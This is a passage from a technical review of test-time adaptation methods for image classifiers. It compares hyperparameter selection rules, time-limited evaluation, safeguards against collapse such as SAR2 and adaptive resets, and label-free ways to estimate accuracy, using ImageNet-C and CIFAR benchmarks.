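Each method had eight candidate combinations of learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. EATA and SAR, the sharpness-aware method of Niu and colleagues, had eight more to cover settings specific to them. The models received the 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5, in batches of ten.

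The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. The source model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and distinct features for different images.

| Selection rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 100 test labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
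| Source accuracy | 28.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Another benchmark | 31.1% | 14.6% | 28.7% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Consistency | 29.8% | 23.4% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Neighbourhood density | 28.0% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 31.8% | 23.4% |

Entropy is a very poor guide for choosing settings for Tent, EATA and SAR because all three minimise it, so selecting for low entropy favours settings that cause collapse. Consistency is a poor guide for AdaContrast for a similar reason. But selecting by entropy gave the best settings for AdaContrast, and selecting by consistency worked well for Tent and SAR. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend, when no labels of any kind are available, judging entropy-based methods by consistency and consistency-based methods by neighbourhood density.

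That advice can also fail. On CIFAR-100-C, the source model scored 53.6%, but SAR scored 48.8% with settings chosen by consistency. With settings chosen by neighbourhood density, Tent scored 40.8% and EATA 39.4%. With settings chosen by entropy, Tent, EATA and SAR again scored far below the source model.

EATA has the highest accuracy in the ImageNet-C table with full labels, but it falls below the source model when its settings come from CIFAR-100-C. It has more settings than Tent, and some, such as its redundancy cut-off, depend on the number of classes, so settings from a 100-class problem may be unsuitable for one with 1,000. Results also varied widely across the three repeats of the test with CIFAR-100-C settings, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points.

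Source accuracy was the only label-free rule that kept all the tuned methods above the source model on both corruption benchmarks. (LAME, which has no learning rate to tune, was slightly below the source model on both.) The rule needs no test labels, but it needs labelled images from the original dataset, which a user may not have. It detects badly damaged models because they also fail on clean images. However, a setting that hardly changes the model also preserves clean accuracy, which may be why Tent scored 3.4 points lower and EATA 7.1 points lower with this rule than when tuned with full labels.

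Choosing settings with 100 labelled test images worked better overall than any of the five rules, and the resulting accuracy was usually within a point of what full labels gave. For an accuracy near 30%, the standard error on 100 images is about 4.6 points. That is small enough to reject a setting that scores 2%, but too large to reliably tell 32% from 36%, which is how EATA lost 3.7 points on ImageNet-C.

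These results come from batches of ten, which make adaptation harder. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-100-C, Tent scored 66.1% even when its settings were chosen by the entropy rule, close to the 67.6% from the best available settings. The rule still failed for EATA, which averaged 44.5%.

### Settings that fail on a longer stream

Cygert and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times to make a longer stream. Tent's best setting did about as well on the long stream (60.4% accuracy) as on the short one (60.2%), but the median of its eight settings dropped from 54.5% to 13.9%. With the same settings, chosen on ImageNet-C, Tent's accuracy fell from 59.6% on the short stream to 28.7% on the long one.

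This fits the TTAB grid, where accuracy depended on how far each batch could move the weights. A longer stream means more updates, so a learning rate that is harmless over one pass can be too high over ten. Tuning on a short stream therefore tends to favour settings that change the weights too much over a long one. AdaContrast, for example, had the highest accuracy on the short CIFAR-100-C stream (64.4%), but on the long one even its best setting scored 49.5%, below the source model.

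### Learning rates for vision transformers

In tests by Niu and colleagues, Tent improved a ViT-Base by 18 points on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Wang and colleagues report the opposite for another ViT-Base in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, where Tent lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 22.3%. They used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16. Changing only the learning rate, to 0.0001, raised Tent's accuracy to 44.9%, which is 8.1 points above the unadapted model.

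The choice of optimiser can matter even more. ROID was the best of the eight methods with Adam, at 53.3%, but scored 6.2% with SGD. Tent improved from 22.3% with Adam to 32.2% with SGD, but was still below the source model. SAR changed by only 1.3 points. A learning rate that suits one optimiser may not suit another, so these results don't show that SGD is bad for ROID in general.

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent also reduced accuracy on different corruptions from those in the 2026 grid. With a ViT-Base and batches of 16, its mean accuracy was 2.3 points below the source model's. Accuracy dropped on all five corruptions for which the source model was wrong more than half the time, including from 24.0% to 8.1% on Gaussian noise, but rose by 1.8 points on brightness. The grid showed the reverse pattern, so treating high source accuracy as a warning sign would have been misleading here.

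An adaptation method that helps one source model may not help a better one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ViT-Base with a Swin transformer on ImageNet-C, accuracy without adaptation rose from 36.8% to 45.4%. SAR had improved the ViT-Base's accuracy by 10.5 points, but it lowered the Swin's by 0.8 points.

### When the images don't wait

Most benchmarks let a method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. A camera keeps recording while the method adapts, so a slow method either falls behind or skips images. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, an early version of a 2024 conference paper by Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, measures how this affects accuracy.

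In this test, batches arrive exactly as fast as the source model can classify them. If a method takes three times as long, it adapts to every third batch. The most recently adapted model classifies the skipped batches, or the source model does if the method carries no changes forward. Every image gets a prediction, but a slow method learns from fewer images. Tent could adapt to about one batch in three, and TTAC-NQ, which aligns the features of test images with those of the training data, to only one in twelve.

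The next table gives ResNet-50's mean accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, converted from error rates. Each method used its recommended settings and started over for each corruption.

| Method | No time limit | With time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| BN-adapt | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| SHOT | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| Tent | 42.7% | 38.4% |
| SAR | 43.8% | 36.6% |
| CoTTA | 38.5% | 32.0% |
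| TTAC-NQ | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| EATA | 48.0% | 44.4% |
| MEMO | 23.7% | 18.1% |

The time limit reversed some rankings. SAR was more accurate than SHOT and Tent without the limit but less accurate than both with it. SHOT even improved slightly when it skipped batches, which suggests that its recommended settings make the weights move too far on a full stream. EATA remained the most accurate, partly because it already skips the gradient computation for many images.

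Under the limit, every method in the table had a mean accuracy at least as high as the source model's, but some again did worse than it on individual corruptions. On defocus blur, the source model scored 17.9%. CoTTA scored 19.5% without the limit but only 12.6% with it. TTAC-NQ tied the source model without the limit and dropped to 13.4% with it. BN-adapt scored 15.0% in both cases, because computing fresh statistics takes almost no extra time.

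In tests by Cygert and colleagues, MEMO was the method least sensitive to its settings, and its accuracy on corrupted images never fell below the source model's under any selection rule. But it took 13 hours to process their ImageNet-C images, compared with 21 minutes for Tent, and under the time limit its accuracy was almost the same as the source model's.

The limit in this test is too strict for some devices and too lenient for others. A camera that takes one picture a minute leaves plenty of time for MEMO. A small processor that can barely run the source model may lack the capacity to adapt on some batches while classifying others, which the test assumes it can do.

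## Which safeguards keep adaptation above the source model?

MEMO avoids accumulating damage by discarding its changes after every image, but it is slow and often gains little. To keep more of the benefit, researchers have tried choosing which images to learn from, changing the objective, holding the weights near the source model, resetting them at the right moment, and altering the images. A user who wants to leave adaptation on needs the adapted model to be more accurate than the source model under every condition, which a good average doesn't guarantee.

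The results for these methods cover only part of that test, because the per-corruption figures below all come from severity 5, while the losses in the 2026 grid came at severities 1 to 3. A method that passes at severity 5 could still lose a point of accuracy on slightly brightened photographs.

### Selecting images and searching for flat minima

Niu and colleagues designed SAR in 2023 for networks with group or layer normalisation, which can still collapse under Tent. For each batch it does the following:

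1. Classify the images and compute the entropy of each prediction.
2. Drop every image whose entropy is above EATA's threshold of $0.4 \ln C$, which is 2.76 for 1,000 classes.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the remaining entropy, and temporarily move the weights uphill by $\rho\, g/\lVert g\rVert$, a step of fixed length $\rho = 0.05$.
4. Compute the gradient again at this displaced point, go back to the original weights, and update them with the second gradient.
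5. Keep a moving average of the entropy, and restore the source weights if it falls below a small threshold.

The third and fourth steps approximate

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} E(x;\,\theta+\epsilon)$$

where $E$ is the entropy. The method therefore judges a set of weights by the worst entropy nearby. Suppose one setting has an entropy of 0.1 that rises to 0.6 within a distance of 0.05, and another has an entropy of 0.2 that rises only to 0.25. Tent prefers the first and SAR the second. In a flat region like that, a bad update from a noisy image should do little harm.

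However, a collapsed network also sits in a flat region, with almost no entropy or gradient, so a search for flat minima doesn't exclude it. The reset in the last step is meant to catch such cases. According to *Adapt in the Wild*, it was triggered only three times in all of SAR's experiments, but adding it raised a vision transformer's mean accuracy on class-ordered images from 54.5% to 58.0%.

SAR takes little compute because it learns from few images. On Gaussian noise with a group-normalised ResNet-50, only 12,710 of 50,000 images passed the filter, and the run took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

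On that network, with ImageNet-C images at severity 5 in class order, SAR beat the source model on average (37.2% accuracy versus 30.6%) but did worse on four of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion. On a ViT-Base, SAR beat the source model on all 15 corruptions.

Lim and colleagues independently tested SAR on CCC, a long stream of gradually changing corruptions, with a batch-normalised ResNet-50. It scored 37.9%, 22.3% and 2.0% on the easy, medium and hard levels, compared with 33.9%, 16.9% and 1.3% for the source model. These gains are small. When they cycled 20 times through four kinds of picture, SAR's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 33.1%, barely above the source model's 32.5%. Together with the 0.8-point loss on a Swin transformer described earlier, these results are decent independent evidence that SAR often helps, and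 good evidence that it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy than the source model.

### Changing the objective

SAR2, the successor that *Adapt in the Wild* introduced in 2025, adds two penalties to SAR's loss. One acts on bias towards particular classes. If a network treats its classes evenly, the average of all their feature vectors should resemble none of them, so the classifier should be as uncertain as possible about it. The penalty, called inequity, measures how far this is from true:

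$$I = \ln C + \sum_c p'_c \ln p'_c$$

where $p'$ is the prediction for that average vector. With three classes, an even prediction gives zero, and a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 gives about 0.70. The other penalty, called redundancy, discourages features from rising and falling together:

$$R = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i \ne j} r_{ij}^2$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between two of them.

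These penalties could do harm if they were computed on a single batch. If a batch contains only dogs, its average should look like a dog, but the inequity penalty would push the network to be less confident in that prediction. SAR2 therefore stores a running average of the features for each predicted class and computes both penalties on these class averages. It uses the stored average for any class missing from the current batch, and makes no updates until it has averages for 100 classes. The class averages depend on the model's own labels, so if the network already mislabels many frogs as ships, its stored "ship" average will be partly frog. This is a weakness in principle, though it didn't prevent good results.

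Region confidence, or ReCAP (2025), changes the entropy objective to account for local consistency, so that minimising entropy favours predictions far from every class boundary. ZeroSiam (2025) puts a small trainable module before the classifier to create two unequal branches, then aligns their predictions while blocking the gradient through one of them. This asymmetry is intended to stop the network from lowering entropy by enlarging its logits or letting a single class dominate. Preventing collapse does not ensure that the adapted model beats the source model, because a network can lose accuracy while still predicting many classes.

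The next table gives results for the group-normalised ResNet-50 at severity 5. Each cell shows mean accuracy, followed by how many of the 15 corruptions left the method less accurate than the source model.

| Method | Class order, restored for each corruption | One image at a time | Class order, never restored by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tent | 22.0%, 11 | 21.5%, 11 | 0.4%, 15 |
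| EATA | 31.6%, 6 | 36.5%, 2 | 23.1%, 10 |
| SAR | 37.2%, 4 | 34.5%, 4 | 27.4%, 8 |
| ReCAP | 45.8%, 0 | 46.4%, 1 | 21.3%, 9 |
| SAR2 | 51.7%, 0 | 53.8%, 0 | 49.3%, 1 |

SAR2 comes closest to passing everywhere. It lost only on brightness, by 0.1 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. ReCAP looks nearly as safe in the first two columns, but in the third it scored between 0.1% and 0.2% on six corruptions in a row, then 53.6% on contrast. An automatic reset probably caused that sudden jump. A method that passes on every corruption when someone restores it each time can therefore still fail badly without those restorations.

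The network matters as much as the safeguard. SAR, ReCAP and SAR2 on ViT-Base all beat the source model on all 15 corruptions in all three columns. Even in the hardest setting, with no restoring, their average accuracies were 60.9%, 61.1% and 63.4%, compared with 29.9% for the source model.

The group that proposed SAR and SAR2 produced all the figures in this table, including the reruns of ReCAP. Its SAR2 results need an independent test, partly because SAR2 uses a learning rate four times SAR's on the ResNet and five times SAR's on the transformer. On the transformer, accuracy averaged over class-ordered, mixed and single-image streams rose from 57.1% with SAR to 62.8% with the redundancy penalty, 61.1% with the inequity penalty, and 64.4% with both. Running SAR at SAR2's learning rate would show how much of that gain comes from the penalties. SAR2 also takes about twice as long as SAR,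 at 226 seconds for 50,000 images.

### Staying near the source weights

A penalty that pulls the weights back towards the source model assumes that the source model is worth returning to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) questions that assumption for CCC's hard level, where a source ResNet-50 gets about 1.3% of images right. Its method, RMemSafe, builds on ROID and weakens the pull when the source model is uncertain:

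1. Run each batch through a frozen copy of the source model and divide the entropy of its predictions by the maximum, $\ln C$. Call the result $H_{\text{src}}$.
2. Compute a reliability score, $R_{\text{src}} = \max(0,\, 1-H_{\text{src}})$.
3. Multiply the penalty by that score, which gives
$$\lambda\, R_{\text{src}}\,\bigl(1 + \alpha H_{\text{adapted}} + \beta D\bigr)\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2$$
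where $H_{\text{adapted}}$ is the adapted model's own normalised entropy and $D$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ.
4. Use the same score to relax a filter that gives images less weight when the two models disagree.

On the hard level, the source ResNet-50's normalised entropy was about 0.74, so the score was 0.26 and the penalty's base weight fell from 2 to about 0.5. If the source model's predictions were completely even, the penalty would be zero and the rest of the loss would not depend on the source model. The paper proves this by substitution, but the proof covers only the loss. In the paper's main tests, RMemSafe also uses resets, which still restore source weights.

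On average, RMemSafe with resets beat the source model on all three levels. With a ResNet-50, it scored 54.7%, 48.4% and 16.2%, compared with 37.2%, 25.7% and 1.3% for the source model. With a ViT-B/16, it scored 64.0%, 58.3% and 16.8%, compared with 58.3%, 48.6% and 13.4%. These runs used the short excerpts of 50,000 images described earlier. Two further results that the paper labels CIFAR-10-C almost certainly come from ImageNet-C. The source model scores 18.15% in these results, far below the 56.5% expected of the named network, and several of the other figures match Lim and colleagues' ImageNet-C results to within 0.15 points.

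The reliability score contributed almost nothing to the gains. When added to ROID with the same resets, the scaled penalty left mean ResNet-50 accuracy unchanged at 38.73%, and the filter added 0.04 points. Most of the total gain of about one point came from combining each prediction with the prediction for the mirrored image, which added 0.89 points but doesn't make adaptation any safer.

A sixteenfold change in $\lambda$ moved accuracy on the hard level by at most 0.21 points, probably because the penalty had little effect at any strength tried. The paper's explanation is that the score multiplies every value of $\lambda$ by about 0.26, but the scaled values still span a sixteenfold range.

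In a separate experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the source model, a CIFAR-10 network, until its accuracy on clean images fell to a chosen level. They then adapted the damaged model to shuffled CIFAR-10-C images over 20 passes.

| Source accuracy on clean images | ROID with resets | RMemSafe with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 74.8% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| 30.7% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
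| 10.0% | 72.7% | 74.2% |

RMemSafe's lead doubled from 0.76 to 1.52 points as the source model got worse. The paper attributes this to the reliability score, but the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.82. The experiments did not include a run of RMemSafe with the score switched off, so the lead could equally come from the mirrored images.

In the last row, a source model that was guessing at random became 74% accurate, so its weights can't have been useless. The researchers had left the stored normalisation statistics unchanged when they added the noise, and replacing them probably repaired much of the damage. Low accuracy in the frozen source model is therefore a doubtful reason to abandon its weights. The same may be true on CCC's hard level, where Press and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.5% to 6.8% by replacing only the statistics.

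Entropy also can't identify a source model that is confident and wrong. To test this, the researchers scrambled the class labels in the source model's predictions without changing its confidence. RMemSafe was then 1.1 points less accurate than ROID with resets on the transformer and 0.2 points more accurate on the ResNet, with only three runs at each level. All of RMemSafe's results come from the paper that proposed it.

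### Resetting when the predictions narrow

RDumb resets every 1,000 updates whether or not anything is wrong. Lim and colleagues replace the clock with a measurement in Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which they add to an existing method such as ETA or ROID:

1. Average the logits over the batch and convert the result to probabilities $\hat p$.
2. Compute the concentration $K_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$. For 1,000 classes it runs from −6.91, when all classes are equally likely, to 0, when one class has all the probability.
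3. Compare it with a running average $\bar K$ of earlier batches, and reset if $K_t > \bar K$.
4. Restore a share of the layers,
$$r = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(K_t - \bar K)$$
up to a maximum of 1, starting from the output.
5. Start the running average again at a high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset.

Suppose $r_0$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_r$ is 1. If the running average is −4.6 and a batch's value is −4.3, the share is 0.5, and ASR restores the last eight of a network's 15 adjustable layers. It starts with the layers nearest the output because training on wrong labels damages them first. This fits the finding that freezing a ResNet's last block protected Tent on a long stream.

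ASR also adds a penalty meant to recover useful changes that a reset erases. The penalty pulls important weights towards an average of earlier adapted weights, and it grows stronger as the adapted and source models' predictions differ on more images.

The trigger will eventually reset even a model that has not collapsed. The running average starts high and falls towards the current value, and ordinary variation between batches will then push one batch above it. These unnecessary resets seem to do no harm. In a test on one ImageNet-C stream, Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to cause more of them, and accuracy improved.

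The next table compares ASR with a reset every 1,000 updates on CCC.

| Network and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA, fixed resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID, fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B/16, source model | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
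| ROID, fixed resets | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID, ASR | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

ASR beats both the source model and fixed resets in every cell. Each figure is an average over long, changing streams, so accuracy may still have dipped below the source model's on particular corruptions. The gains over fixed resets are about two points on the easier ResNet levels and about seven on the hard one. ASR has some advantage in this comparison because Lim and colleagues chose its settings on a small part of a held-out stream from that hard level, while Press and colleagues chose RDumb's interval without using CCC.

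Both the timing and the partial resets seem to matter. With ROID on the hard level, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 16.0% when ASR restored every layer each time, and to 17.2% when it reset every 20,000 updates instead of using the trigger. That interval is twenty times RDumb's, so the result doesn't show how well partial resets would work on a shorter schedule. Accuracy is also sensitive to the choice of measurement. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of the logits, accuracy on the hard level was 0.7%, below the source model's.

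*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* independently reran ASR on its shorter streams. With a ResNet-50, ASR again improved ROID at every level, by 1.1 to 1.5 points. With a ViT-B/16 on the hard level, ASR lowered ROID's accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%, whereas Lim and colleagues had found a rise from 14.3% to 28.1% for the same combination. The length of the streams may explain the difference. Plain ROID may not have had time to deteriorate over 50,000 images, which would leave the resets with little damage to repair.

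In the transformer results, ROID with ASR must also have been less accurate than the source model in at least one of the nine runs, although the means don't show this. The means differed by only 2.5 points, but the standard deviation was 16.3 points for ROID with ASR and 5.8 for the source model. The standard deviations could not differ this much, with means this close, if ROID with ASR had matched or beaten the source model in every run.

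Blocking resets whenever the source model's reliability score was below 0.40 raised RMemSafe from 16.8% to 23.6% on this level. But the researchers compared four thresholds on the same nine runs, so the improvement might be smaller in a new test.

### Changing the images

Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, correct CLIP's tendency to favour certain classes on corrupted images. Methods such as ZERO average predictions over many altered copies of an image, but a cropped or recoloured copy of a noisy photograph is still noisy. Panda makes images that keep the noise and lose the object:

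1. Cut all the images in a batch into small patches and shuffle them together.
2. Assemble new images from the patches, one for every ten originals.
3. Encode these scrambled images and average their embeddings into a single vector $\bar n$.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the embedding $v$ of each real image, so that $d = v - \beta\,\bar n$, and classify $d$.

CLIP scores a class by multiplying the image embedding by the embedding $t_c$ of its description. With Panda, the score becomes

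$$d \cdot t_c = v \cdot t_c - \beta\, \bar n \cdot t_c$$

so each class loses a fixed amount for the whole batch, and the classes that the scrambled images resemble lose most. Suppose a noisy frog scores 0.25 for "frog" and 0.27 for "ship", while the scrambled images score 0.18 and 0.24. With $\beta = 0.5$, the frog's scores become 0.16 and 0.15, and the prediction is right.

Deng and colleagues support the subtraction with a theorem about a simple two-class model. If the corruption contributes as much variation as the object, accuracy is 75% without subtraction. Subtracting a signal that has a correlation of 0.8 with the corruption raises accuracy to 83% at the best $\beta$, 0.8, but overcorrecting with a $\beta$ of 2 lowers it to 70%. The theorem is only a loose guide to Panda because it lets the subtracted signal vary from image to image, whereas Panda subtracts the same vector throughout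 a batch. Panda could also fail on class-ordered images, because patches cut from a batch of dogs still show fur.

The table shows mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Benchmark | CLIP, unadapted | CLIP with Panda | Tent | Tent with Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.0% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.8% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.5% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 28.2% |

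ZERO's average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 29.5%, below that of unadapted CLIP, and Panda raised it to 33.3%. These averages come from the paper that introduced Panda, and an average gain of two or three points could easily hide a loss on one corruption.

Diffusion-based restoration adapts the test images instead of the classifier. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step. DDA, a method from 2022, uses one to move each test image closer to the training images before the classifier sees it. Because the classifier's weights never change, errors can't build up across images, and the order of the images doesn't matter.

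Freezing the classifier prevents collapse, but accuracy can still fall below the source model's on some corruptions. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that DDA raised the group-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 17.9% to 42.5% but lowered it on fog from 33.6% to 13.7%. DDA was less accurate than the source model on six of the 15 corruptions with this network, and also on six with the ViT-Base. Niu and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that a diffusion model can't be expected to undo every kind of corruption.

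On more mildly corrupted images, DDA was less accurate than the source models even on average. With all the corruptions mixed at severity 3, it scored 52.3% on the ResNet and 53.2% on the transformer, compared with 54.0% and 53.8% for the source models. It also took about 2.9 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, or 41 hours for one corruption.

### How much restraint?

The simplest restraint is to let the weights move less. A rough model shows why this can't be enough. Let $m$ be the distance the weights have moved, and suppose the change in accuracy is

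$$\Delta(m) \approx a\,m - b\,m^2$$

With $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, accuracy is 2 points higher than the source model's at a distance of 2 and 6 points lower at a distance of 6, so limiting how far the weights move turns a loss into a gain. But $a$ is negative if the first steps reduce accuracy. With $a=-1$, the loss is 1.5 points at a distance of 1 and about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1. A tighter limit shrinks the loss, but only a distance of zero removes it. To beat the source model on such a condition, a method has to move the weights in a different direction.

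MEMO adapts cautiously, which limits its gains as well as its losses. On the group-normalised ResNet-50 with class-ordered images, its worst loss was 2.6 points, compared with 31.8 for Tent, but its average gain was only 0.7 points. Gradient clipping involved a similar trade-off, as the only caps that prevented collapse also removed most of the benefit. SAR2 gained 21.1 points on the same images without losing on any corruption, despite its higher learning rate. Its penalties target particular harmful changes, towards one class and towards correlated features, which may be why it can change the model so much without reducing accuracy.

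Constraining adaptation more strongly can reduce accuracy. When Press and colleagues doubled EATA's penalty on a ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 16.5%.

If overshooting caused that fall, as suggested earlier, there is a simple remedy. Instead of taking a gradient step on the penalty, one can blend each weight directly with its source value, which multiplies its distance from that value by

$$\frac{1}{1+2\eta\lambda\omega}$$

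The gradient step multiplies a weight's distance from its source value by $1 - 2\eta\lambda\omega$. With EATA's learning rate $\eta$ of 0.00025 and an importance $\omega$ of 1.5, this factor is −0.5 when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 2,000 and −2 when it is 4,000, so doubling the penalty makes the distance grow instead of shrink. The blended update's factors are 0.4 and 0.25, and under that update a stronger penalty always brings the weight closer to its source value. Rerunning EATA with the blended update on the same transformer would show whether overshooting was the problem.

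## Can the loss of accuracy be noticed without labels?

No safeguard tested so far keeps every network more accurate than its source model on every stream, so users need a way to tell when adaptation starts to reduce accuracy. Confidence takes almost no computation to monitor, but entropy minimisation raises it whether or not the predictions improve, so high confidence doesn't show that adaptation has worked.

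In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading a model's confidence can be as a guide to its accuracy. They ran Tent on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100-C images at severity 5 and estimated its accuracy from its average confidence on each batch. When Tent was reset before each corruption, the estimate was off by 17.3 percentage points on average. When it ran through all 15 corruptions without a reset, its accuracy fell and the estimate's average error grew to 58.3 points. Both figures are after temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence.

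Very low entropy can still signal collapse, so Niu and colleagues used it to trigger resets in SAR. When Lee and colleagues added this trigger to other methods, it raised Tent's accuracy by 24.1 points but did not improve EATA's. Restoring EATA's source weights after every batch raised its accuracy by 51.3 points, so EATA must have failed badly without setting off the trigger. Press and colleagues saw the weights grow only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight growth is no better as a warning.

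### Estimating accuracy from unstable predictions

In their 2024 paper on entropy minimisation, Press and colleagues used adaptation itself as a measuring instrument. If a network already separates the classes well, tightening its clusters should change few predictions. Their method, Weighted Flips, has four steps:

1. Classify 1,000 of the new images with the source model, and give each a confidence rank $c_i$, from 0 for the least confident prediction to 1 for the most.
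2. Adapt the model to the new data for 1,000 updates with RDumb.
3. Classify the same 1,000 images again, and add up the ranks of those whose predicted class has changed. Call the total $W$.
4. Convert the total to an accuracy in per cent:
$$f(W) = 0.00036\,W^2 - 0.32\,W + 75.66$$

If 100 predictions change and their average rank is 0.5, then $W$ is 50 and the estimated accuracy is 60.6%. Press and colleagues fitted this curve to clean ImageNet photographs and the four corruptions reserved for tuning, then used it on everything else.

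Over 23 datasets, the estimates had a mean absolute error of 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best competing method. The worst error was 21.61 points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. On ImageNet-C the error was 4.79 points, higher than the 2.23 points for the competing method, which compares the model's outputs on new and familiar images.

Weighted Flips estimates the accuracy of the source model, not the adapted one. It can't show whether adaptation helped, because it counts a changed prediction the same way whether the change made it right or wrong. Even an equally good estimate for the adapted model would be far too coarse to detect a one-point drop in accuracy. For a model that is right half the time, about 48 randomly chosen labelled images would give an accuracy estimate with the same average error as Weighted Flips.

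AETTA estimates the adapted model's accuracy on every batch. It runs the model once normally and ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and counts how often the predictions disagree. Suppose similar networks, trained separately, split 80 to 20 between two classes on a certain kind of image. Two of them chosen at random disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the first class is correct for 80% of such images and the second for the rest, a randomly chosen network is also wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate if the dropout copies behave like independently trained networks and the share of networks that predict a class equals the chance that the class is correct.

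A collapsing model violates the second assumption, since its copies can all agree on the same wrong class. AETTA corrects for this with

$$\text{error} \approx \left(\frac{E_{\text{avg}}}{\ln C}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement}$$

where $E_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and $C$ is the number of classes. If the model uses all classes equally, the factor is 1. If the entropy falls to 80% of its maximum, the factor is 1.95, and a disagreement of 20% becomes an estimated error of 39%.

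With many classes, this correction can take effect even when nothing is wrong. Confident predictions for 64 images can cover at most 64 classes, so the entropy of their average is at most about $\ln 64$, which is 60% of the maximum for 1,000 classes. The factor is then about 4.6.

The next table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over six adaptation methods, when a ResNet-18 received the 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5.

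| Basis of the estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on labelled clean images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

AETTA may be better than these figures suggest. Lee and colleagues compared each estimate with the accuracy on a single batch of 64 images, which varies by chance. For a model that is right half the time, an estimate exactly equal to its long-run accuracy would still be about 5 points off on average. Averaging over many batches would remove this chance error but not a constant bias, and the published averages don't separate the two. AETTA's theorem doesn't limit the error for a particular model. The theorem also includes a correction term that the method leaves out because measuring it requires labels.

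The estimates are good enough to detect a collapse. Lee and colleagues reset the model when estimated accuracy declined over ten batches or fell below a threshold such as 20%. This raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, but false alarms lowered it by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which had been working.

### Alarms with a guarantee

Sequential tests can limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole stream, however often the user checks. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, built one from a betting game. They first record the entropies of the source model's predictions on held-out clean images, which need no labels. For each test image, they compute $u$, the share of those clean entropies that are lower than the new one. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and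 1. The game starts with one unit of toy money, and each image multiplies the money by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(u - 0.5)$$

where the stake $\epsilon$, between −2 and 2, must be set before seeing the image.

If entropies still follow the clean distribution, this factor averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching 100 units to at most 1%. If the stake is 1 and every image has $u = 0.8$, each image multiplies the money by 1.3, so it passes 100 units after 18 images.

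The guarantee concerns entropy, not accuracy. Bar and colleagues' test detected even the mildest brightness change on ImageNet-C, but it would also detect heavy noise, on which adaptation may help a great deal. They warn that a change in the mix of classes could also trigger it. The test can also miss a failure if the model's entropies look normal but its predicted labels are wrong. And because the bet responds only to the average $u$, the test would miss a shift that gave half the images a $u$ of 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

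The same game also guides an adaptation method, POEM, which updates the model so that its entropies match the clean ones instead of shrinking towards zero. On clean ImageNet photographs, the stake stayed near zero and the weights barely changed. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, a vision transformer averaged 67.4% accuracy with POEM, 64.1% with EATA and 51.7% without adaptation. But matching the entropies removes the difference that the test detects, so the lack of an alarm after adaptation is weak evidence that the predictions are right.

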